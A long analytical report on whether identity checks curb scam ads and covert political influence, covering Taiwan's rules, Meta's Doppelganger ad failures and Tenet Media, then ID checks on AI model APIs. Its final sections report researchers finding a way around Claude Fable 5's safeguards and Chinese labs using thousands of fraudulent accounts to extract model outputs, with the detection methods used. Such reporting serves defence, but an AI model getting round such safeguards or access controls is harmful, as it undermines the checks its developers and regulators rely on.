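A platform that fails to act on suspected scams may have to compensate the victims jointly with the scammer. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), and the government can restrict access to the platform for serious or persistent violations. The verification checks vary with the risk, and some are light. One accepted method is a one-time password, which proves little more than control of a phone.

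Meta's staff wrote that Taiwanese regulators had told the company it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. They estimated that ads breaking Meta's rules on deception or banned products were worth about $342 million a year there, or 18% of its Taiwanese ad business. It would have taken 1,900 fines to equal that amount. Taiwanese police had asked platforms to take down about 50,000 investment ads in the second half of 2023, according to Taipei Times (2024). Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

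The fines Taiwan later imposed were far smaller. The first, in May 2025, came to about $17,000 per ad, less than a tenth of what Meta's staff had feared. In June the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million over 23 cases and found "a major systematic oversight" in how it managed ads, Taipei Times (2025) reported. The fines for 2025 totaled about $590,000, less than 0.2% of the $342 million. Threatening fines of that size would probably have had little effect on Meta.

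Compliance was uneven. Of 1,763 Facebook ads that the Taipei city government reported in June and July 2025, 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser, according to TVBS. The disclosure duty had been in force for about six months by then.

### How far scam ads fell

The available figures for Taiwan measure different things and disagree widely.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who counted |
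| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment scam ads detected per week | 77,484 (2024 peak) | About 388 (June 2026) | Digital ministry |
| Impersonation scam ads detected per week | 38,139 (2024 peak) | About 670 (June 2026) | Digital ministry |
| Scam ads once verification began | No figure published | Down by up to 29% | Meta |
| Scam ads that Meta removed per month | About 350,000 (March 2024 to December 2025) | About 480,000 (January to mid-July 2026) | Meta |
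| Money lost to telephone and online fraud | August 2024 | Down 71% (July 2026) | Police |

The first two rows, from *United Against Fraud* (2026) by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, show falls of 98% or more. They compare an average with the worst week of 2024, which makes any decline look larger. They also reflect all of Taiwan's measures, including a public reporting website and the ministry's own AI scanning. In December 2025 the ministry credited the fall to stricter regulations. Six months earlier it had said at a press conference that AI scanning had cut fake celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). The verification duty began partway through that period, and the ministry has not published how many of these ads remained at that point.

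Meta's 29% is the best estimate of the effect of verification alone, because the company measured scam ads immediately after the change. The figure is the top of a range, covers Singapore as well as Taiwan, and comes from a company with a reason to want a low number. Even so, it roughly fits the earlier finding that swindlers often pass identity checks. Meta also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problem advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still produced a good deal of it.

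Scammers are still submitting ads, and Meta was removing more of them each month in 2026 than before, either because scammers submitted more or because it caught a larger share. The removal rates in the table come from totals of 10.9 million ads since March 2024, in the ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, and 3.1 million for the first half of 2026, in KOCPC (2026), a technology blog.

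The police figure for losses, which KOCPC also reports, is the most encouraging because cleaning up an archive can't affect it. But it also includes fraud by telephone and private message, and it compares only two months. In a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA, 2026), 82% of Taiwanese respondents still reported coming across investment scams.

### Ads rerouted to other countries

Some of the ads that disappeared from Taiwan went elsewhere. A Meta advertiser can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software divides the budget among them. Suppose a scammer pays $1,000 to reach people in Taiwan, Thailand and Brazil. When Taiwan starts to require verification, the software stops showing the ad there and spends the money in Thailand and Brazil instead. The scammer doesn't have to do anything, and Meta still gets most of the $1,000.

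This happened in Meta's own experiments. Its staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue from the blocked ads was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the same "would go for harm as well". Reuters reports that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue this way but gives no percentage. The worldwide fall in scam ads was therefore smaller than the fall in Taiwan, by an unknown amount. An ad in which a fake Taiwanese tycoon recommends shares is presumably harder to reuse in another country than an ad for a miracle cure.

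Meta could have prevented the rerouting by stopping an advertiser's campaign everywhere once the advertiser failed to verify in Taiwan, though this would have punished some honest businesses that skipped the paperwork for one small market. Meta's staff concluded that unless verification was "enforced globally", the company would mostly be relocating scams. In briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, which he may never have seen, they also warned that regulators in the countries receiving the extra fraud were likely to crack down too.

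Meta has continued to add countries one at a time. In October 2025 it announced checks for advertisers that meet its risk criteria and whose ads reach Thailand, including through global campaigns (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*).

### Financial advertisers in Britain

British rules on financial ads require proof of a licence as well as of identity. Since September 2021, Google has required financial advertisers to show that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, has authorised them. Within months, the FCA's enforcement chief said the requirement was already curbing the growth of suspicious promotions in Google searches (Reuters, 2021). Google's *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* claims a "pronounced decline" in reports of scam ads but gives no number.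 Google also told a parliamentary committee that the rule had affected its revenue, according to National Technology News' *Google says financial ad crackdown has impacted revenue*.

The check did not keep out every unauthorised firm. Three years after Google announced it, the FCA described a "trend of aggressive sponsored promotions" by such firms, particularly on TikTok and in paid Google ads, MLex reported. Google had allowed some exemptions from the start, including one that let an approved reseller advertise without its own authorisation if an authorised firm vouched for it, MoneySavingExpert (2021) noted.

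Meta made a similar commitment voluntarily in 2022. The FCA tested it over one week in November 2025 and found 1,052 ads for currency trading and other high-risk products from advertisers it had not authorised, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026). The FCA had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of these ads to Meta, so Meta could have stopped more than half of them by acting on those reports, without verifying anyone new. Meta said it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because no one outside Meta knows how many such ads ran in total.

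Reuters also submitted an ad promising returns of 10% a week in both Britain and Australia, without ticking the box that declares an ad as financial. Australia can fine platforms up to A$50 million (about $35 million) for failing to detect scams. Britain's power to penalise platforms for paid scam ads will not take effect until at least 2027. Meta approved the ad in Britain. In Australia it recognised the ad as financial despite the empty box and asked for proof of authorisation. The test shows that Meta had software able to catch an undeclared financial ad and was not using it in the same way in Britain, though a single ad can't show how reliable either system is. Meta attributed the Australian result to improvements in its process there but did not describe them.

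Meta and Google are subject to the same law in Taiwan, so their results there can be roughly compared. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed 26,074 scam ads there and Google removed 418, according to police figures in Taipei Times (2025). Google's longer experience of verifying advertisers may explain some of the gap. People also use the two companies' products differently, and scammers who impersonate celebrities may prefer a social network.

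### Scammers and political sponsors

All of these results concern fraud. Scammers have to make a profit, so each blocked account and each day's delay makes fraud less attractive to them. Covert political sponsors expect to lose money. The Internet Research Agency never needed to earn back the roughly $100,000 it spent on ads, and at that scale a check that costs $20 or even $500 to get past is a minor expense. Taiwan's 29% therefore probably overstates the share of covert political ads that a universal check would stop.

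Rerouting ads to other countries matters less in politics. A scammer can take money from people in Brazil instead of Taiwan, but a sponsor trying to swing an election in Moldova gains nothing when Meta shows the ads in Brazil. That sponsor has to get past verification, buy the ads through a front, or reach Moldovans by some means other than ads.

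## Whether covert influence fell

Taiwan's government could count scam ads before and after it required verification. Covert political campaigns are much harder to count, because a campaign that hides its sponsor well looks like ordinary politics.

### The missing comparison

To show that verification prevented covert influence, a researcher would need to know how many hidden sponsors tried to buy ads before and after it began, how many succeeded, and what the others did instead. Facebook opened its US ad archive in the same month that it began verifying advertisers, so the archive has no earlier period to compare with.

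Counts of the campaigns that platforms catch can't fill this gap. If a platform found 20 covert networks one year and 10 the next, but caught half of them in the first year and a tenth in the second, the true number rose from 40 to 100. Neither count includes sponsors who gave up when they saw the ID form or those whom nobody found. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company has so far disrupted 53 covert networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. These numbers depend on where Meta looked as well as on who was active.

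A platform could produce better evidence by introducing the check at different times in similar countries and publishing how many attempts it blocked in each. The sponsors' records would also help, because they would show which plans the check had stopped. Such records rarely become public, but in 2024 an anonymous source leaked thousands of files from a Russian company that had been buying covert ads on Facebook for two years.

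### The Doppelganger campaign

The company was the Social Design Agency (SDA), an IT and public relations firm. It and another Russian company, Structura, ran Doppelganger, a campaign named after its copies of real news websites. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) lists clones of *Le Monde*, *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and Fox News, along with fake sites for NATO and the French foreign ministry. Articles on these sites accused Ukraine's government of Nazism and corruption and argued that sanctions on Russia were failing. The operators used fake Facebook pages to buy ads that led people to the clones, and abandoned many of the pages after one ad.

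Meta exposed the campaign in September 2022 and named the two companies that December. The European Union sanctioned both in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024. Britain sanctioned the SDA in October 2024. Meta kept selling the companies ads despite the sanctions.

*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025), a report by the research groups CheckFirst, AI Forensics and Reset.Tech, compared 452 cartoons from the SDA's leaked files with the pictures in Doppelganger ads. The software used could recognise a cartoon despite added borders or other small changes. It found 76 of the cartoons in 360 ads, and 68% of those 76 appeared in an ad within a week of being drawn. One cartoon's file dates from 2 April 2024, two weeks after the US sanctions. The next day Meta showed that cartoon to French users in two ads, which reached 11,295 and 9,202 accounts.

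### Estimating what the ads cost

AI Forensics had already collected more than 8,000 Doppelganger ads that ran between August 2023 and October 2024. It took them from the archive that EU law requires Meta to keep, which gives each ad's reach but not its price or clicks. The leak supplied the missing rates for both. It contained 480 screenshots of Ads Manager, the page where Facebook shows advertisers their results. The screenshots, which the SDA's staff took between May and July 2022, recorded at least 15.2 million views, 74,000 clicks and $48,000 of spending.

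The SDA had paid an average of $3.22 per 1,000 accounts reached, and 0.57% of the people reached had clicked. Bouchaud and colleagues used these rates to estimate payments and clicks for the later ads. Their summary gives about $338,000 in payments to Meta and 123,000 clicks, while the body of the report gives $330,616 and 192,000 clicks, a click estimate about 56% higher.

- **Cost per ad:** $338,000 / 8,000 = about $42
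- **Cost per click, from the summary:** $338,000 / 123,000 = about $2.75
- **Cost per click, from the body:** $330,616 / 192,000 = about $1.72

Both cost-per-click figures overstate the cost for ads meant to produce clicks, because many of the later ads had no link. For ads with links, the 2022 rates imply about 56 cents a click. At $3.22 per thousand accounts, a $42 ad reached about 13,000 accounts.

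The report gives a margin of error of only $2,300 for the payments, but this assumes that prices were the same in 2024 as in 2022, and a change in Meta's prices could easily cause a larger error. The SDA probably spent more in total, because the researchers covered only France, Germany, Poland and Italy and can't have found every ad. The leak ties 360 ads directly to the agency's artists. The attribution of most of the others relies on AI Forensics' earlier detection work.

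Sanctions did not visibly reduce the spending. By these estimates it averaged about $26,000 a month in the last quarter of 2023, $29,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $32,000 from April to July.

### Where each check failed

| Stage | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Opening an account | The 2022 screenshots show at least 170 fake accounts |
| Declaring the ad | The operators did not declare their ads as political, so Meta did not ask for ID |
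| Naming the payer | The operators entered randomly generated names, such as "Prof. Abdullah Schulist" |
| Screening for sanctions | The SDA's name did not appear, and the leak does not show how the payments got through |
| Reviewing the ad | Meta approved 34 more copies of one cartoon ad over a single weekend |
| Removing the ad | Meta usually acted within a day, and new pages replaced the old ones |

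We can learn little from Doppelganger about whether a Russian agency could get past Meta's ID check for political advertisers, because the SDA avoided the check. For example, five ads about homeless children in France ran in January 2024 without an ID check or a label and reached more than 180,000 users.

Sanctions screening was also harder here than with the ads for Ilan Shor, which openly promoted him. To connect "Prof. Abdullah Schulist" with the SDA, Meta would have had to trace the money or recognise the campaign's usual methods. A requirement to name a real payer would have been more useful than screening. Under the EU's existing disclosure duty, Meta accepted whatever the advertiser typed, and some advertisers typed "Fake" or a full stop.

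*Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads*, a March 2024 report by DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, found 568 ads, most of them in French. Meta typically removed both the ads and their pages within one day. That was fast compared with its removal of the scam networks, but the ads often had time to reach people. One German ad, which cost less than $100, reached over 4,130 people in a single day. After Meta removed one page, DFRLab found 75 others with the identical name still active. Ads aimed at Ukraine disappeared from Meta's archive once Meta had deleted them.

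Checking every advertiser would have made this method much more expensive. Each throwaway page might have needed its own verified person, at $500 each, the price someone offered Reuters' reporter. A $42 ad would then have cost $542, and 8,000 of them would have cost over $4 million. The operators could have cut that cost by running many pages under one verified name, but then Meta could have removed all those pages together.

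### Meta's reply and the agency's minutes

When AFP asked Meta about the estimate, the company pointed to its earlier threat reports, one of which had acknowledged that Doppelganger ads were running. According to the Kyiv Post's version of AFP's article, Meta said it was the first technology company to uncover the campaign and had blocked tens of thousands of related posts. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) says the company blocked the vast majority of the campaign's attempts to run ads, typically before anyone saw them.

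Meta's claim and the researchers' finding could both be true. If Meta blocked nine ads in ten, the SDA would have had to submit about 80,000 to get 8,000 through. Meta has not published how many ads it blocked, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate. Even a high blocking rate would not explain why Meta approved 34 copies of an ad that was already running.

The SDA's minutes partly support Meta. In June 2024 a staff member told a meeting that "political advertising on FB has been completely disabled." The minutes describe Germany as "100% disabled" but say that loopholes remained in France, Poland and Italy. Bouchaud and colleagues know of no ban on political ads in those countries at the time, so the staff were presumably describing ads that Meta kept rejecting. The staff also discussed moving to other platforms, using pictures without links, and mixing political messages with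 harmless material.

This is better evidence than a company's report on its own performance, because the SDA's staff had no reason to flatter Meta. It also fits the spending estimates, which reach the full $330,616 by July 2024 and leave nothing for August to October, although the last row of the researchers' table may cover a longer period than its label states. But the SDA had been buying ads for two years by then. The minutes also credit the blocking of political content, and Meta describes detecting accounts, pages and web addresses, but neither gives identity verification as the reason.

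Doppelganger was still running ads in 2026. According to Meta, it stopped in late January for more than a month, returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary before the election there, and resumed targeting France and Germany in late May. Its ads are now usually a picture with a short slogan and no link, so they no longer bring readers to the cloned websites that the campaign was built around.

Regulators have been slow to deal with the political ads. The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, the same month AI Forensics published its study of the campaign, but the Commission's preliminary findings of December 2026 cover only scam ads.

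### Ad spending in Meta's takedowns

When Meta announces that it has removed a covert network, it often states how much the network spent on ads. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, a third-party compilation, lists these figures for 2018 to 2025. Its total is unreliable because it counts Doppelganger's first $105,000 twice, but the individual entries are useful. The three 2026 rows below come from Meta's own report.

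| Reported | Network | Main targets | Ad spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | Internet Research Agency | Russia and nearby countries | $167,000 |
| July 2018 | Accounts with links to the agency | United States | $11,000 |
| August 2020 | Internet Research Agency | United States, Britain, Algeria, Egypt | $480 |
| August 2020 | CLS Strategies, a US public relations firm | Venezuela, Mexico, Bolivia | $3.6 million |
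| September 2022 | Doppelganger | Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine, Britain | $105,000 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | LT Media, a Vietnamese firm | Lebanon, United States, France and others | $1.2 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Russian network using African freelancers | Nigeria, Mali, South Africa and others | $107,300 |
| August 2026 | Network run from Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, Libya and others | $27,600 |
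| August 2026 | Network run from France and Spain, probably for Russians | France and several African countries | $21,400 |
| August 2026 | Network run from Russia | Hungary | $1,400 |

The best case for verification is the fall in Russian spending aimed at Americans. The Internet Research Agency spent about $100,000 before verification began. The networks that Facebook removed in July 2018 and August 2020 had spent $11,000 and $480, respectively. Another of the agency's networks, removed in September 2020, had spent $4,800, but it targeted Turkey and Europe as well as the United States. Crude purchases like those of 2016 have largely disappeared from the record.

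Verification probably caused some of the decline. But a US grand jury had indicted the agency three months before the check began, and Facebook's investigators had started looking for its accounts. Some of the money may also have gone into ads that nobody has found. The available figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

Covert ad buying in general did not disappear. By September 2022, Doppelganger had spent as much on ads in the EU as the Internet Research Agency spent on its American ads in two years, although Meta also required political advertisers in the EU to verify themselves. Two of the largest spenders in the table are commercial firms, which can pay in ordinary currencies and have practice at buying ads. The small sums in the 2026 rows may not reflect a decline, because they could also mean that Meta caught these networks early, that the networks had little need of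 ads, or that the big spenders escaped detection.

### Unpaid posts, clones and other platforms

A sponsor that can't buy political ads can still post for free. One network that Meta removed in 2026 seems to have changed its methods because of the advertising rules. Meta concluded that the operators were trying to avoid its rules on political ads. Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, paid for patriotic ads with no political content. Once the ads had attracted followers, the network posted political material to them without paying. About 184,200 accounts followed its pages. The Internet Research Agency had used a similar method in 2016.

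Displacement, the move of a blocked activity to another channel, country or provider, is hard to prove. Doppelganger already used cloned websites and fake commenters when it was buying large numbers of Facebook ads. One group of its fake profiles, women named Odette who supposedly worked for Netflix, posted links under articles on popular pages. These methods can't have been a response to the rejections of 2024.

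The shift between platforms is better evidence. In November 2024 the operators paused their efforts to reach people in the United States, Ukraine and Poland through Meta's apps. Meta said they did not appear to have made the same change elsewhere. By January 2025 they were posting on Bluesky, a small rival to X, where accounts with AI-generated profile photos replied to well-known users. Meta has an interest in saying its competitors have the bigger problem, but the SDA's minutes also record a discussion of other platforms.

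Click records suggest that ads on Meta brought in only part of the campaign's traffic. Bavarian intelligence obtained data from two of the campaign's servers covering May 2023 to July 2024. EU DisinfoLab reports 828,842 clicks, about 250,000 of them from Germany and a similar number from France. Those two countries alone account for more than twice as many clicks as the higher estimate for the campaign's Meta ads in four countries. The periods differ slightly, and some of the clicks may have come from bots or researchers. Still, the campaign would probably have kept most of its readers even if checks on Facebook advertisers had been perfect.

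The people behind Doppelganger have since divided their work into smaller campaigns. In one, ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, promoted the "Strong Armenia" party before Armenia's June 2026 election. It used Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and invented people such as "Ani", a 25-year-old in Berlin who gave frank opinions about Armenia. In another, it ran slanted opinion surveys about Moldova under the name of a fictitious research institute, then advertised the results as statistics. As part of the same campaign, it placed flattering articles in the United States about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev on websites that publish for a fee, then paid to promote them.

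A separate Russian network created a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and placed its fabricated papers on academic hosting sites. The network spent $6,400 on ads and had only about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. Meta found it through a tip from OpenAI.

Judging by the number of elections it targets, Russia shows no sign of giving up covert influence. The EU's diplomatic service found that Russia targeted elections in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire in 2025, according to an extract published by the Social Science Research Council.

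### Tenet Media

Paying commentators avoids the advertising system. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over payments to a company in Tennessee. The indictment did not name the company, but its description matched Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. Prosecutors alleged that RT had secretly sent the company about $9.7 million in less than a year, nearly 90% of the money it received.

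According to the indictment, the founders knew that the money was Russian but told two of the commentators that it came from a wealthy European banker called Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. Several of the commentators said afterwards that they had been deceived. They had real audiences and gave opinions under their own names, so an identity check would have confirmed who they were without revealing who was paying them.

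The sum was almost 30 times the estimated spending on Doppelganger's ads in Europe after the EU's sanctions. Tenet's videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube, or about 60 cents a view, while Doppelganger paid about a third of a cent for each account it reached. A person who chooses to watch a favourite commentator is presumably worth more to a sponsor than one who scrolls past a cartoon, but the price difference is still very large. If advertising checks push some sponsors towards paying commentators, the checks make influence considerably more expensive.

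The Tenet case is weak evidence that ID checks on advertisers pushed covert influence into paid commentary. RT had lost many of its television distributors after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and according to the indictment, it used covert projects to reach audiences without them. It would have had a reason to pay commentators even if Facebook had never asked advertisers for ID.

Banks had a better chance than platforms of noticing the payments. The money came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and some transfers carried notes describing them as purchases of electronics. A bank that knew its customer made political videos would have had good reason to question payments from a foreign company for electronics.

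### Reach and persuasion

Spending measures a sponsor's effort and views measure its reach, but neither shows whether anyone changed their mind. Doppelganger's ads reached roughly 100 million accounts by the researchers' own rates, counting an account once for each ad that reached it. Yet the AFP article in the Kyiv Post reported that Doppelganger's content had not attracted a large audience on any platform.

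The SDA had its own reasons to exaggerate. In one internal document, it tried to measure the campaign's success by how often European fact-checkers wrote about its stories, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain on that basis. Its staff also collected foreign press coverage of Doppelganger for a report on their work. Guillaume Kuster, the head of CheckFirst, told AFP that part of the campaign's success was the coverage denouncing it. A contractor can stay funded for years on such evidence, so the campaign's persistence doesn't show that it persuaded voters.

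The strongest study of persuasion is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). It covers the agency's unpaid Twitter posts and did not measure the effect of ads. Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans several times during the 2016 campaign and recorded which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each person's feed. They could then compare how views changed among people with more and less exposure.

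One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and the most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans, who were unlikely to need persuading to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

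The study was observational, because people chose which accounts to follow, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect that mattered in a close state. It also covers only Twitter, whereas the agency's ads ran on Facebook and Instagram and could reach people who had never chosen to follow its pages. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the agency's posts swayed many voters. The ads were a much smaller part of the agency's work than the posts. If their effect was similarly small, even a check that stopped all of them would have changed few votes in 2016.

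## Identity checks and resale on frontier model APIs

OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government ID in April 2025, seven years after Facebook first asked political advertisers for one. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an ID and a live selfie a year later. Both companies also have to deal with resellers.

### Who has to show what

| Check | Who may face it | What the company looks at |
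| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI identity verification | Individual users, and people acting for API customers | Physical government ID, and a selfie on request |
| OpenAI business verification | API customers and advertisers | Legal name, address, registration details and intended use |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Security researchers and their employers | Vetting of the applicant, and protection of the account against theft |
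| OpenAI partner review | Services that connect users directly to its models | The service's safeguards |
| Anthropic identity verification | Individual users | Physical government ID, and a live selfie on request |
| Anthropic business verification | Organisations | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a representative's ID |
| Anthropic regional policy | All users and organisations | Location, headquarters, majority ownership and control |
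| Google Cloud sign-up | Cloud customers, including resellers of Claude | Payment card |

OpenAI checks the link between a person and an organisation, which Facebook failed to do when VICE News posed as 100 senators. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may compare a customer's name with business or tax registers and ask for proof that the applicant can act for the organisation. OpenAI now also sells ads, and it requires business verification from advertisers but no personal ID, whereas Facebook in 2018 checked the person but did not check the organisation's name.

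Each person can verify only one account or organisation. When the scheme began, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in *Business Standard*, so one willing person could have verified about four a year. The stricter limit makes it harder to run hundreds of accounts on a single genuine ID, as an advertiser could with Facebook pages. But a customer who fails the check keeps whatever access it already had, so the check protects only certain models and features.

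Some ordinary ChatGPT users are also asked to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users that the company occasionally needs a copy of their ID. 新智元's Chinese article *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that in June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live video selfie. One screenshot doesn't show how many people received the request.

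Anthropic is vague about when it asks users to verify their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists access to "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks and other safety measures as occasions for a check. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described a narrower requirement, which applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Used this way, the check follows suspicious behaviour, whereas Meta checks political advertisers before they run their first ad.

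Anthropic also restricts who may own its customers. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* applies the rule wherever the customer operates. A new version of the policy, which Anthropic called a clarification, has been in force since 12 November 2026 and also covers companies controlled by people or organisations in those places, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

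The owners are hard to identify. The business details that Anthropic lists on its verification page don't include their names. A registration number can be used to find them in a country with a public ownership register, but the United States has none. A Chinese-owned company registered in Delaware could probably open an account, although the policy gives Anthropic grounds to close it once it learns who owns the company.

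OpenAI's programme for security work goes further than identification. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. It gave an approved user the demonstration but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, did both. OpenAI offers that version to a smaller group under stronger verification and monitoring.

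Individuals who use the most permissive models must protect their accounts against phishing. This is sensible because a vetted account is worth stealing, as Adam Klotz's verified Facebook page was. OpenAI said that wider access would require more confidence about "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized", neither of which a passport shows.

Many customers use a model without having an account at the company that made it. They may reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, or use a gateway, a service that offers several companies' models through one connection. The platform or gateway then decides whom to let in. Google requires a payment card to open a cloud account, according to Okta, a company that makes identity software. A card is weak evidence of identity, because the Internet Research Agency could already buy stolen bank details in 2016.

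On 20 November 2026 OpenAI began reviewing services that connect users directly to its models. EconoTimes reports that these partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. The rule makes approved resellers partly responsible for their clients, and Meta could have applied a similar one to its Chinese agencies. It does not cover resellers who never ask for approval.

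### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the general public. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and far fewer people could use it. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

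Anthropic later said that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to GovConWire. Its ID check had existed for two months, but few users had gone through it, and it was not designed to establish nationality. Anthropic accepts either a passport or a driving licence, and a foreigner living in Ohio can have an Ohio licence.

Collecting passports from every account holder would not have been enough either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a nationality rule also covers people who use a model indirectly, through their employer's software or an automated agent. Suppose an American bank has built Claude into a tool for its staff. Only the bank knows which of its programmers are Indian or German citizens. To obey the order without shutting the models down, Anthropic would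 have needed every business customer to check its own users and block some of them, starting that evening.

The government issued the order because it was concerned about the model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a workaround. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would have kept little from them. Even if the government's concern was justified, an American criminal could have used the same technique, because the order did not restrict Americans' access.

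The government announced on 30 June that it had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), published in *Fortune*, described the restored access as global. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that customers regained access through Anthropic's API, its coding tool and other platforms the company controls.

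Identity checks seem to have played no part in Fable 5's return. Once the government withdrew the restriction on foreigners, Anthropic no longer had to tell them apart from Americans. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which refers to the model, not its users. The accompanying changes also concerned the model. Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic invited outside researchers to report ways around its safeguards.

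新智元 reports that on 10 June, two days before the order arrived, Anthropic emailed users about its new privacy policy, which allows for ID checks. The policy took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back, which could make it look like a response to the order.

The government took a different approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the same month. At its request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of partners, and the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A short list of approved customers avoids having to sort millions of strangers by nationality, but it would be very hard to run a public product this way.

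### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic reported the best-documented abuse of a frontier API in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three in the West but accounted for only about 1% of the total.

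The 16 million exchanges were spread over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 each. Anthropic did not give the period. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, which would not look unusual for one person's account, let alone a company's. Use probably varied widely between accounts, though. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts. If that meant 500, each handled 6,800 exchanges, and the other 23,500 accounts averaged about 560.

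A limit on each account's use would therefore have had little effect on most of these accounts. Anthropic instead looked for similarities between them. It said a typical request told the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such request was harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all drawing on the same narrow ability. Anthropic then identified who was behind the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

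Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that someone was coordinating the accounts, because thousands of unrelated customers would be very unlikely to switch so quickly in the same proportion.

When TechInformed covered the allegations, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics called Anthropic hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without permission, and that others suspected it wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. These are reasonable criticisms of Anthropic's motives, but they don't bear on whether the accounts were fraudulent. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 made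 a similar accusation against Chinese entities, citing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

Anthropic said afterwards that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A company wants to attract all three groups with easier or cheaper access.

### The relay market

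The laboratories bought their access from resellers known as relay services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic described that service's other customers as cover for the laboratories' requests. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Anthropic and the White House misunderstand the trade. She writes that relay services are used by professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers in China, as well as by AI laboratories.

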